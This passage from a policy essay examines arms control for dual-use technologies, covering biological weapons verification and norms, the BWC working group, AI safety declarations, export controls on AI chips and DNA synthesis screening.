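Putin has repeatedly made binding limits on missile defence a precondition for further nuclear cuts. Péczeli thinks the United States is unlikely to accept a cap on numbers but considers transparency feasible. She cites a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, for the United States and Russia to exchange plans for the number and location of their interceptors over, say, the next ten years. They would update the plans annually and give perhaps three years' notice of any change. Russia could then respond to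 the defence that the United States actually intends to build, instead of the largest one it can imagine.

Such an exchange would do little for China, which is not part of the proposal and has refused to join nuclear talks. China also has far fewer warheads than Russia, so a defence large enough to stop North Korea but too small to concern Russia could still give China a reason to build more.

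## Treaties and norms, and the suspicion that defences arouse

China's concern about American interceptors is an example of the security dilemma. Part of the fourth premise of the case for denial is that defences do not provoke rivals in this way. That is doubtful for missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972 for this reason. Vaccines and disease surveillance seem far less threatening, so if even they alarm rivals, the problem extends well beyond missiles.

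The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell whether others are preparing to attack or defend. Both conditions hold in biology. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) cited estimates that a new biodefence vaccine cost $300 million to $400 million and took eight to ten years to develop, whereas a state could turn a pathogen into a weapon in two or three. Newer vaccine methods have narrowed that gap, but defensive and offensive work are still as hard to tell apart as before.

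### Why biodefence can look like weapons work

Vaccine researchers often have to handle the same pathogens as weapons scientists, with much the same equipment and training. Some defensive projects resemble weapons work even more closely, because they aim to find out what an attacker could do. Koblentz reports that in 1999 the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small plant that could have produced biological agents, for only $1.6 million, to learn how easily a hostile group could do the same without attracting attention. A foreign intelligence service that discovered the plant would have had trouble believing that its purpose was defensive.

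Nathan Paxton, who edited the essay collection for NTI, gives the example of botulinum toxin, or Botox. The United States regulates it as a dangerous agent but also makes it in vast quantities, mostly for medical and cosmetic use. Iran makes it too, and is a major destination for cosmetic procedures. Paxton thinks observers will interpret a factory that makes the toxin mostly according to what they already believed about the country.

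Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten weapons programmes would build a high-security laboratory, and so would eight in ten honest biodefence programmes. A rival who had put the chance of a weapons programme at 10 per cent should raise it to 11 per cent after seeing the laboratory, and one who had put it at 80 per cent should raise it to 82 per cent. The two rivals would still disagree about as much as before.

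Governments and experts have often wrongly suspected countries of seeking biological weapons. A study by W. Seth Carus, cited in the introduction to the NTI collection, found that 44 countries had come under suspicion since 1915. Eighteen of them probably never had a programme, and another three only considered one.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that people in the Soviet programme did not believe the renunciation and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. They had some grounds for suspicion, since American biodefence research continued at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old centre of the weapons programme. According to the former American diplomat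 Raymond Garthoff, US intelligence had also used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret weapons work.

The renunciation also proved little about American intentions, because the government was giving up weapons it did not much want. Biberman writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that Nixon saw little military value in them and hoped that giving them up would reduce criticism of American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

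Still, disbelief can't fully explain why the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing a treaty against biological weapons in 1972. Influential Soviet scientists had told their leaders that genetic engineering would make the weapons much better, and the treaty did not provide for inspections. Some officials may have used the supposed American programme as an excuse.

Russia's recent accusations are harder to explain as honest mistakes. In 2022 its foreign ministry accused the Pentagon of funding military-biological laboratories in Ukraine, and its defence ministry said the laboratories planned to spread deadly pathogens through migratory birds, bats, reptiles and mosquitoes. The US State Department called this absurd, arguing that nobody could stop the birds from endangering Russia's neighbours as well as Russia. That November, Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an inquiry,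 and only China voted with it. When the Pentagon published its Biodefense Posture Review in August 2023, Russian officers cited it as further evidence of American military ambitions in biology.

Russia's motives are clearer in an earlier case. In 2018 it made similar claims about the Lugar Center, a US-funded public health laboratory in Georgia. Georgia invited foreign experts to visit that November, and they reported nothing suspicious. Russia was also invited but declined, and it kept making the accusation, although a government that really feared the laboratory would have wanted to see inside.

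Transparency can correct an honest mistake, but it has no effect on an accuser who already knows the truth. It may still help with others who hear the accusation, some of whom take it seriously. In 2022, for example, a member of the US Congress introduced a bill to stop American funding for the Ukrainian laboratories. Biberman also warns of a "cry wolf effect", in which repeated false alarms make states slower to respond to a real one. The United States has contributed to the distrust. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its military reportedly ran a covert campaign in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese vaccine.

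### What the Biological Weapons Convention does

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It also bans equipment for delivering them in war. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons.

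This wording allows vaccine research and also covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. Its drawback is that whether a flask is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it, which an inspector cannot see.

The convention has no inspectors. Tristan Volpe of the US Naval Postgraduate School writes in his NTI essay that the negotiators deliberately left out verification because the Soviet Union would have found inspections unacceptably intrusive. The United States accepted this partly because it thought other countries had little reason to cheat.

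Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a verification protocol from the 1990s until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ehinger's *Norms Against Bioweapons Use Are Unraveling* gives the main objections, which were that inspectors might expose trade secrets worth billions of dollars, contaminate valuable stocks or reveal genuine biodefence plans. Christopher Shays, a Republican congressman, had asked in 2000 whether a protocol would be more than "a temporary nuisance to a determined violator".

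Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this underrates how much inspections disrupt a weapons programme. A programme that expects inspectors has to stop work or move it, and can easily lose fragile organisms and practical knowledge in the process. Repeated inspections also make detection more likely. If each annual visit to a secret weapons site has a one in five chance of exposing it, and the visits are independent, the chance of exposure over ten visits is almost nine in ten.

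Inspectors would, however, spend most of their time at honest laboratories. If they visited 100 of these each year along with the one weapons site, and 2 per cent of the honest visits raised a false alarm, they would raise two false alarms a year and make one real discovery about every five years. Inspections would still be useful, but members would need a calm way to settle the false alarms, which a country could easily use for propaganda.

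In place of inspections, members have agreed to send annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures. These cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks. A rival can compare them with its own intelligence, so a country whose declarations match that intelligence for many years may earn some trust. But for most of the system's history, fewer than half the members have sent a declaration in any given year, and nobody checks the ones that arrive. When journalists revealed the 1999 plant in 2001, critics complained that the United States had not declared it.

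The latest attempt to strengthen the convention is close to its deadline. Members set up a working group in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the group's seven topics, which include verification, transparency and new science. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports by the observer Richard Guthrie.

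The talks are further from success than that figure suggests. The group works by consensus, and if the whole report fails, no country has to stand by the parts it accepted. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm in the formal meeting what they had accepted in informal talks. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. Exporting and importing countries also disagreed, as they have for decades, about when a government may refuse to sell biological equipment.

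The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and a review conference will consider the result in 2027. Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would not bring inspections. The draft would create one mechanism for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification. These would improve a treaty with so few institutions, but they would do little to reassure a government that suspects its rival today.

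### The dead zone

Volpe thinks the technology itself is a large part of the problem. He and the political scientist Jane Vaynman studied efforts to limit weapons technologies over the past 150 years. They argue that an arms control agreement must reveal enough for members to catch cheats without exposing their other military secrets. How hard this is depends on whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy.

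| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairly isolated technology** | Long-range missiles: states can verify limits without great difficulty | Nuclear fuel production: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them |
| **Deeply embedded technology** | Many conventional weapons: inspections may expose secrets, though states need less intrusive ones | Biotechnology, cyber capabilities, space systems and AI models: the "dead zone" |

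Nuclear fuel and biotechnology both have peaceful and military uses that are hard to tell apart, but only the nuclear treaty has regular inspections. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy. An inspector with access to any laboratory that might make a biological weapon would see drug companies' secrets and the details of national biodefence. Volpe describes the Biological Weapons Convention as the only arms control agreement reached in this "dead zone", where uses are hard to distinguish and inspections would reveal too much, and considers it ineffective because it lacks verification.

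He may be asking too much of verification. His argument is about inspections good enough to detect violations, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants inspections that disrupt weapons programmes even when they detect nothing. Such inspections could be less intrusive. His framework explains why governments have rejected inspections more convincingly than it shows that inspections would fail.

Volpe suggests two ways round the problem. The first is to control a small part of the technology that outsiders can recognise. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which were clearly military. But manufacturers increasingly made smaller drones, and by 2012 the rule covered only 7 per cent of drone systems. The second is to regulate what states visibly do instead of what they own, which means relying mainly on norms.

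### How norms restrain

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or people should behave, whether or not a treaty records it. Concern for their reputations can lead governments to follow a norm, but only if somebody is likely to find out when they break it.

Habit can keep anyone from considering a weapon in the first place. An army that has not trained with a weapon for 50 years has no units, plans or budget for it, and no officers whose careers depend on it, so probably nobody will suggest using it in a crisis. A taboo is stronger still, because people who find a weapon revolting may refuse to use it even if they are sure they would get away with it. This makes taboos particularly valuable against weapons that are hard to trace.

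Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, argues in her NTI essay that governments neglect the taboo against biological weapons. She describes a taboo as a combination of disgust, social rejection and a tendency to treat the forbidden thing as uniquely important. Using disease as a weapon arouses a special disgust because disease is invisible and gets inside the body, and because it means using medical knowledge to harm. The Biological Weapons Convention calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

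Yet Bentley says most policies try to change the attacker's calculations through investigation or attribution, and treat the norm as a by-product. She wants governments to strengthen the taboo directly. They could train officials to understand it, use formal agreements to address the human suffering biological weapons cause, and condemn biological warfare as wrong in itself rather than as a strategic mistake. Her model is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which supporters designed to stigmatise those weapons.

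Realists, who believe that states mostly follow self-interest, reply that governments avoid biological weapons because they are not very useful. Bentley answers that experts disagree about this, so something else must explain the restraint. Her conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a general who thinks the weapons are useless will avoid them even if experts disagree. Both explanations fit the fact that most of the 23 countries that had or probably had programmes gave them up by the time they joined the convention.

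More worryingly, norms may fail against the attackers people fear most. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, and the first senior scientist defected only in 1989, so revulsion among the staff did not stop it either. A sect that wants mass death may be drawn to biological weapons partly because they are horrifying. Bentley's advice to emphasise the unique awfulness of disease could even draw such people's attention to it, much as official warnings drew al-Qaeda's.

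Norms can still hinder these attackers through the people around them. A supplier, colleague or relative who finds the weapon disgusting is more likely to report what they have seen, and allies are more likely to join in punishing an attack. Defences and access controls are still needed, but they may have fewer attackers to stop.

### A rule that everyone can check

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites. More than 30 other countries have since made the same promise, and 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution supporting it in December 2022. Volpe uses this as his main example of a rule about behaviour. Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons had failed during the Cold War, partly because so much peaceful space technology could serve as a weapon. The new rule covers tests that create debris, which any country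 with good tracking equipment can see, so countries can check compliance without inspecting factories or guessing at intentions. Russia's test in November 2021, for example, left more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track.

Most of those countries gave up nothing by making the promise, since they had no such missiles. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed a satellite with one, and of these only the United States has made the promise. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The promise also leaves countries free to own the missiles, jam signals or attack satellites in a war.

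It will take a long time to find out whether the pledge restrains anyone. The four countries destroyed four satellites between 2007 and 2021, about one every four years, so a few years without a test would prove little. The rule does at least make any future test harder to excuse and gives other governments an agreed reason to object.

Volpe acknowledges that a rule of this kind lets others respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when the damage is a cloud of debris, but it would be much worse for an epidemic.

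### Do defences crowd out diplomacy?

A government that feels safe behind its defences may put less effort into treaties. Ehinger describes something similar in American policy, saying that Washington rejected verification and then turned to "other avenues", chiefly military threats. His example concerns punishment more than denial, but defences could have the same effect. A government with a bigger biodefence programme also has more secrets to keep from inspectors.

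The opposite view goes back to the early days of arms control. Péczeli recalls that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in 1961 that arms control and deterrence serve the same security objectives. A country with good defences can sign a treaty more safely, because a rival gains less by cheating.

Both arguments can be right, depending on what the treaty requires of a country. Suppose it must give up its own weapons, which would save it 15 units in spending and accidents. If there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will cheat and do 100 units of damage, the expected loss is 20, so the country refuses. If defences halve the damage, the expected loss falls to 10 and the country signs.

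Now suppose the country has no weapons to give up, and the treaty offers inspections that would cut the expected damage from a rival's weapons from 35 units to 20. The inspections would do 10 units of harm through disruption and lost secrets, but they would prevent 15, so the country accepts them. If defences halve the damage from the rival's weapons, the inspections prevent only 7.5 units, and the country refuses them.

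Most countries gave up biological weapons long ago or never had them, so today's talks resemble the second case. The worry about crowding out is therefore reasonable in theory, but the American record offers less support for it. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, before the anthrax letters set off a great expansion of its biodefence. In August 2026 its delegates questioned legally binding verification while their government was standing down parts of that biodefence, so weaker defences did not make it keener on treaties. Support for defences and treaties may depend more on how seriously politicians take the threat.

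### Declarations on artificial intelligence

Volpe puts AI models in the dead zone too, and governments have so far produced declarations about them more readily than treaties. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They also wanted countries to share incident reports (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), but their call does not itself make testing mandatory.

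The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November and went further in that companies also signed it. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The best way to judge the text is to ask what would break each promise.

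| Promise | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|
| Developers will have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use | Having no such mechanism, though outsiders would struggle to find out |
| Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little, since the text does not say who decides what is appropriate |
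| Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format | Publishing nothing, though they can call findings sensitive |
| Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Failing to set one up, which anyone could notice |
| Signatories see value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help | Almost nothing |

The declaration also commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised. It has no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that it sets no shared limits on risk either, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

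CeSIA is right about the text as it stands, but Péczeli's account of informal arms control suggests why governments might want it anyway. Such pledges are quick to negotiate and easy to adapt, and influential supporters can sometimes turn them into lasting norms, though states can also drop them easily. The promise to publish evaluations is the best place to start, because outsiders can see whether the results appear. A deadline for the first results would make that promise much stronger.

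### Making defences less alarming

Putting a civilian health agency in charge of biodefence, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends, would remove one cause of suspicion but would not be enough by itself. The Soviet Union hid much of its weapons programme inside Biopreparat, which claimed to make civilian medicines. Civilian laboratories are reassuring only if they publish most of their work, employ foreign researchers and let visitors in. Armed forces will still need to do some research of their own to protect their troops, and rivals will watch that research most closely.

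Governments should therefore declare the projects that look most suspicious, because a rival who discovers an undeclared one will doubt everything they did declare. Russia has proposed that members declare their military laboratories abroad. The United States could offer to accept this if every member, including Russia, also declared its military laboratories at home. Everyone would know more about these laboratories if Russia agreed, and other countries would learn something about its motives if it refused.

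Foreign experts can then check some of these declarations through peer review, in which they visit a laboratory and discuss its work. Georgia's experience suggests that peer review will not stop a determined accuser from repeating the charge, but it gives other governments an independent account. Hosts choose what to show, so the visits are most convincing when they include military sites. The United States, Britain and Russia began exchanging visits under a 1992 agreement, but the exchanges broke down before the visitors reached Russia's military laboratories.

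Sharing defences eases a different fear, that a country is preparing an attack. A country planning to release a contagious disease would want to vaccinate its own people first, so a large secret stock of an unusual vaccine would reasonably alarm other countries. If the country has promised part of the stock to the World Health Organization and helped others to make the vaccine, it gains much less advantage from an outbreak. Sharing also protects more people from natural disease. Governments may find it hard to keep such a promise in an emergency, when their own voters want every dose, so they should hand over some of the vaccine beforehand.

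Rules about visible conduct would work best if they applied before an epidemic had spread. For example, countries could promise to admit an international team within a fixed number of days after an unusual outbreak. Everyone would see a refusal, though it would not prove guilt. Ehinger proposes a ban on attacking biological laboratories, following fighting around such sites in Ukraine and Sudan. Iran submitted a paper on the same subject to the August 2026 talks. Satellites could often detect an attack, but governments would still argue over whether the laboratory had been peaceful.

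## Export controls as a way to gain time for defences

Export controls can work against a rival that has agreed to nothing, because a government imposes them on its own companies, whereas a treaty binds only the governments that accept it. The controls make an attack more expensive and less likely to succeed only as long as the attacker cannot get the restricted technology elsewhere, so much of their value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

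### How the controls work

A government's control list sets out the goods, software and technical knowledge that companies need a licence to export. The entries describe items by their performance, such as a chip's processing power or a fermentation tank's capacity, to separate the dangerous ones from ordinary products. Officials consider who the buyer is and how they plan to use the item, and may refuse the licence, grant it or attach conditions. Many countries also have end-use controls, which require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted sale if the exporter knows that the buyer has a forbidden purpose. Officials can visit the buyer later to check that the goods are still there.

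These checks can be slow. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had diverted Nvidia's AI chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and its agents inspected Megaspeed a month later, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In November 2026 the US treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had not put the company on a trade blacklist even though four agencies had wanted it there, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with all relevant laws.

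If one country refuses a sale, the buyer may be able to go to another, so exporting countries coordinate. The Australia Group, an informal body of about 40 governments, has kept shared lists of chemical and biological materials and equipment since the 1980s. Its members agree to consult one another before selling something that another member has refused to sell.

The Wassenaar Arrangement does a similar job for conventional weapons and dual-use technology, but more loosely. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, explains that the arrangement's 42 members maintain a common list and exchange information about sales, but each decides what to license. The arrangement names no target countries. Russia is a member and, according to the article, has obstructed updates to the list. China is not a member. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*,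 Goswami's study for the Takshashila Institution in India, points out that the list changes only by consensus, which has made it harder to add newer technologies such as surveillance software.

### The adaptation buffer

Export controls are most effective before an attacker has a capability, and become less effective as the capability spreads. A vaccine factory is still useful when everybody has the capability, though it does nothing to prevent its spread.

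The difference matters especially for AI, because the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner separates two policy aims. One is to limit who can build the most advanced systems of the day, which will continue to need enormous computing power. The other is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. Toner thinks the second aim is unrealistic for more than a couple of years, because a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can soon run on a good laptop.

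She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Real nuclear controls never faced this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that they were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb still needs enriched uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limiting the spread of AI blocks good uses along with bad ones and gets harder as the number of developers grows.

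Toner instead proposes treating the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that governments and companies delay the capability's spread, for instance by keeping the newest models private for a while, and that researchers get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts earlier.

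In a hypothetical case, a dangerous capability appears today and would become widely available in 8 months without export controls. The controls delay this by 6 months, but the defences take 18 months to build.

| Situation | Capability spreads in month | Defences ready in month | Months without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Controls | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Controls, and a forecast 4 months ahead | 14 | 14 | 0 |
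| Controls that also slow the defenders by 6 months | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The controls are worth having even though they leave a gap of four months. If attackers have a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in each unprotected month, the controls reduce the chance of at least one success from about 26 per cent to about 11 per cent. Defenders can close the gap by starting earlier or working faster. They can also use temporary measures during the gap, such as extra staff at hospitals and power companies or a stronger threat of punishment. If nobody builds the defences, the controls only postpone the danger from month 8 to month 14.

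Something close to this may already have happened in biology. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had opened for models that help novices make known pathogens. An 18-month programme begun that spring would have finished in autumn 2026, but the United States spent part of that time standing down biodefence institutions.

Toner allows that the buffer may be too short. Critical infrastructure may be very hard to fix, and someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer for that new ability would be close to zero, and export controls could not lengthen it.

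### What earlier controls achieved

The longest trial of technology controls against a major power was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's part in CoCom, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. That would be ample time to build most defences. But Mountain was judging his own programme, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that the CIA soon afterwards found that weak enforcement was letting the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

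The controls also seem to explain only part of the lead. The Soviet Union obtained a good deal of Western technology through smuggling, spying and purchases in third countries, but its economy was bad at absorbing it. China is much better at this. When the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chips and software, Huawei responded by developing its own operating system and expanding into new products.

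A single sale could undo much of what export controls had achieved. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had far quieter propellers than before. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. A spy ring had already told Moscow how well the Americans could track its submarines, and the machinery helped Moscow make them quieter.

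CoCom's list also tended to grow. Officials meant to restrict only militarily important goods, but computers and machine tools have both civilian and military uses. In 1976 a report for the Pentagon recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how, since that was what the Soviets most needed. This made sense, but it further blurred the line between military and civilian technology. A longer list is harder to enforce, and it gives allied companies more reasons to sell restricted goods anyway.

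Export controls since the Cold War have had similar results. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), a University of Maryland study, found that efforts to deny technology "slowed but rarely stopped" determined buyers and encouraged them to develop their own. Cooperative arrangements, which give countries access to a technology in return for accepting safeguards, were weaker than some governments wanted but lasted longer.

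Gallagher and colleagues then assessed five technologies: satellite navigation and timing, quantum computing, quantum sensing, computer vision and hypersonic weapons. They judged computer vision too widespread and too dependent on software to control. The quantum technologies and navigation could be controlled for a time, but the danger was not clear enough to justify the cost to industry. Only hypersonic weapons passed both tests, and only if the aim was to limit the number of countries that have them, since China and Russia already do. The researchers admit that these placements are subjective.

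According to Goswami, denial works when a few cooperating countries control the supply and the target can neither develop a substitute nor find another seller. He considers nuclear technology the best example. He puts the Australia Group's biological controls in a category he calls the "Paper Wall", because the group's members cooperate well but too many other suppliers exist. Even nuclear controls have delayed the spread of weapons more than they have prevented it. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the main suppliers began to coordinate their controls in the 1970s.

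### American controls on AI chips

AI software is easy to copy, but the chips used to train and run the largest models are not. Very few companies can make them, and the United States and its allies control much of the machinery and design software needed to do so. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022 and bans exports of its most advanced chips to the country.

For a long time, Chinese companies could legally use restricted chips in other countries. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the scheme and did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, AsiaOne reports, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

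Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the replacement, which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022. The rule combines the computing power of networked data centres that operate as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train a single large model that way.

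Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule also abolished an earlier control on exporting AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so American policy now relies more on hardware controls.

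The trade in older chips has depended on Beijing as well as Washington. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip, but in January 2026 China told its customs agents to block them. Nvidia still made some sales, earning $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China in its third quarter. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

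Export controls seem to have had a large effect on China's computing power. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the American research group Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Fast memory is the main obstacle. In a more detailed analysis, Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each unit of it, for a combined gap of about a hundredfold.

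Smuggling has weakened the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Trade records provide some support for this, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) suggest that the official figures miss much of the trade, and point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

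Chan told Congress that China has less computing power because of limited capital as well as export controls. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. On these figures, Chinese companies would get about 16 per cent as much computing as American ones, or 25 per cent without the extra cost, so lower spending explains more of the gap than the controls do. Chinese companies might well spend more, though, if they could buy better chips.

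The effect on Chinese models is harder to see because nobody knows how far behind they would have been without controls. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 they have trailed the best American models by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The best argument for keeping the controls is that this lead in chips is growing and would be easy to give away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Supporters can add that the seven-month lag arose under controls with large loopholes, so it may understate the lag that stricter controls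 would produce.

Opponents can reply that an enormous advantage in computing has gained the United States only seven months, while giving China a strong reason to become self-sufficient. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China met 41 per cent of its own demand for AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10 per cent in 2020. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95 per cent to under 60. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that American companies bear the cost of compliance and lose customers to foreign competitors that face looser rules.

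The short lag between models is a better objection to the controls than China's growing self-sufficiency, because a country can supply a larger share of its own chips and still have far too few. Both sides also argue mainly about competition between two states, but a terrorist or criminal can misuse a published model without a large data centre. Chip controls help against that kind of misuse only by delaying the day when a developer beyond American control publishes an equally capable model. If the controls account for half of the seven-month lag, they give defenders three or four extra months.

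### Screening orders for DNA

Export controls do not cover sales within a country, and some of the most worrying attackers may be domestic, as the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was. Gene-synthesis screening also controls access, but it applies to domestic buyers too. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check whether the customer is a genuine researcher with a good reason to want it. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order and can ask for more information or refuse it.

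Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily and at their own expense. This has the same weakness as an export control that only one country applies, since a customer refused by one company can go to another that doesn't screen. In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision. A law that applied to every supplier would also cover privately funded buyers, whom a condition on research grants doesn't reach, and would stop companies that don't screen from undercutting those that do.

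Screening software needs regular updating too. The researchers whose AI-redesigned proteins got past most screening programs in 2025 told suppliers about the problem before publishing. This gave suppliers a small-scale adaptation buffer, which they used to update their software. The updated software caught most but not all of the redesigned sequences.

Like other access controls, the screening of DNA orders will weaken as the technology spreads. Laboratories can already buy machines to make DNA themselves, so governments will need to require manufacturers to build similar checks into these machines. Screening will also do little against a state, which can make its own DNA. It is most useful against individuals and small groups, whom vaccines and threats of punishment are least likely to deter.

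### When controls slow the defenders

The last row of the timing table describes a control that achieves nothing because it delays defenders as much as attackers. An amendment to the Wassenaar list came close to doing this. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" after reports that repressive governments had bought European spying tools to use against dissidents. The amendment targeted systems for creating and operating such software, but its wording also covered tools and information that security researchers use to find and fix weaknesses.

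The problem became clear in 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the change. Companies protested that an engineer might need a licence to tell a colleague in another country about a newly discovered flaw. That year Hewlett-Packard, unsure how to comply, withdrew from a Tokyo contest that rewards researchers for finding flaws and reporting them to manufacturers. The United States abandoned its proposal and took the issue back to Wassenaar. In December 2017, four years after the original decision, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. Any delay from the original wording would have affected mostly defenders, because criminals do not apply for licences.

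The new chip rule could have a milder version of this effect. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips to protect local banks now needs an American licence, while an American-owned data centre in Malaysia does not. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro cannot deliver servers that customers there have already ordered. Some of those customers were probably supplying China, but the others have to wait too. Congress is also considering a bill to make allies such as Japan and the Netherlands match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The bill would close gaps, but CoCom's history suggests it could also make those allies less willing to cooperate.

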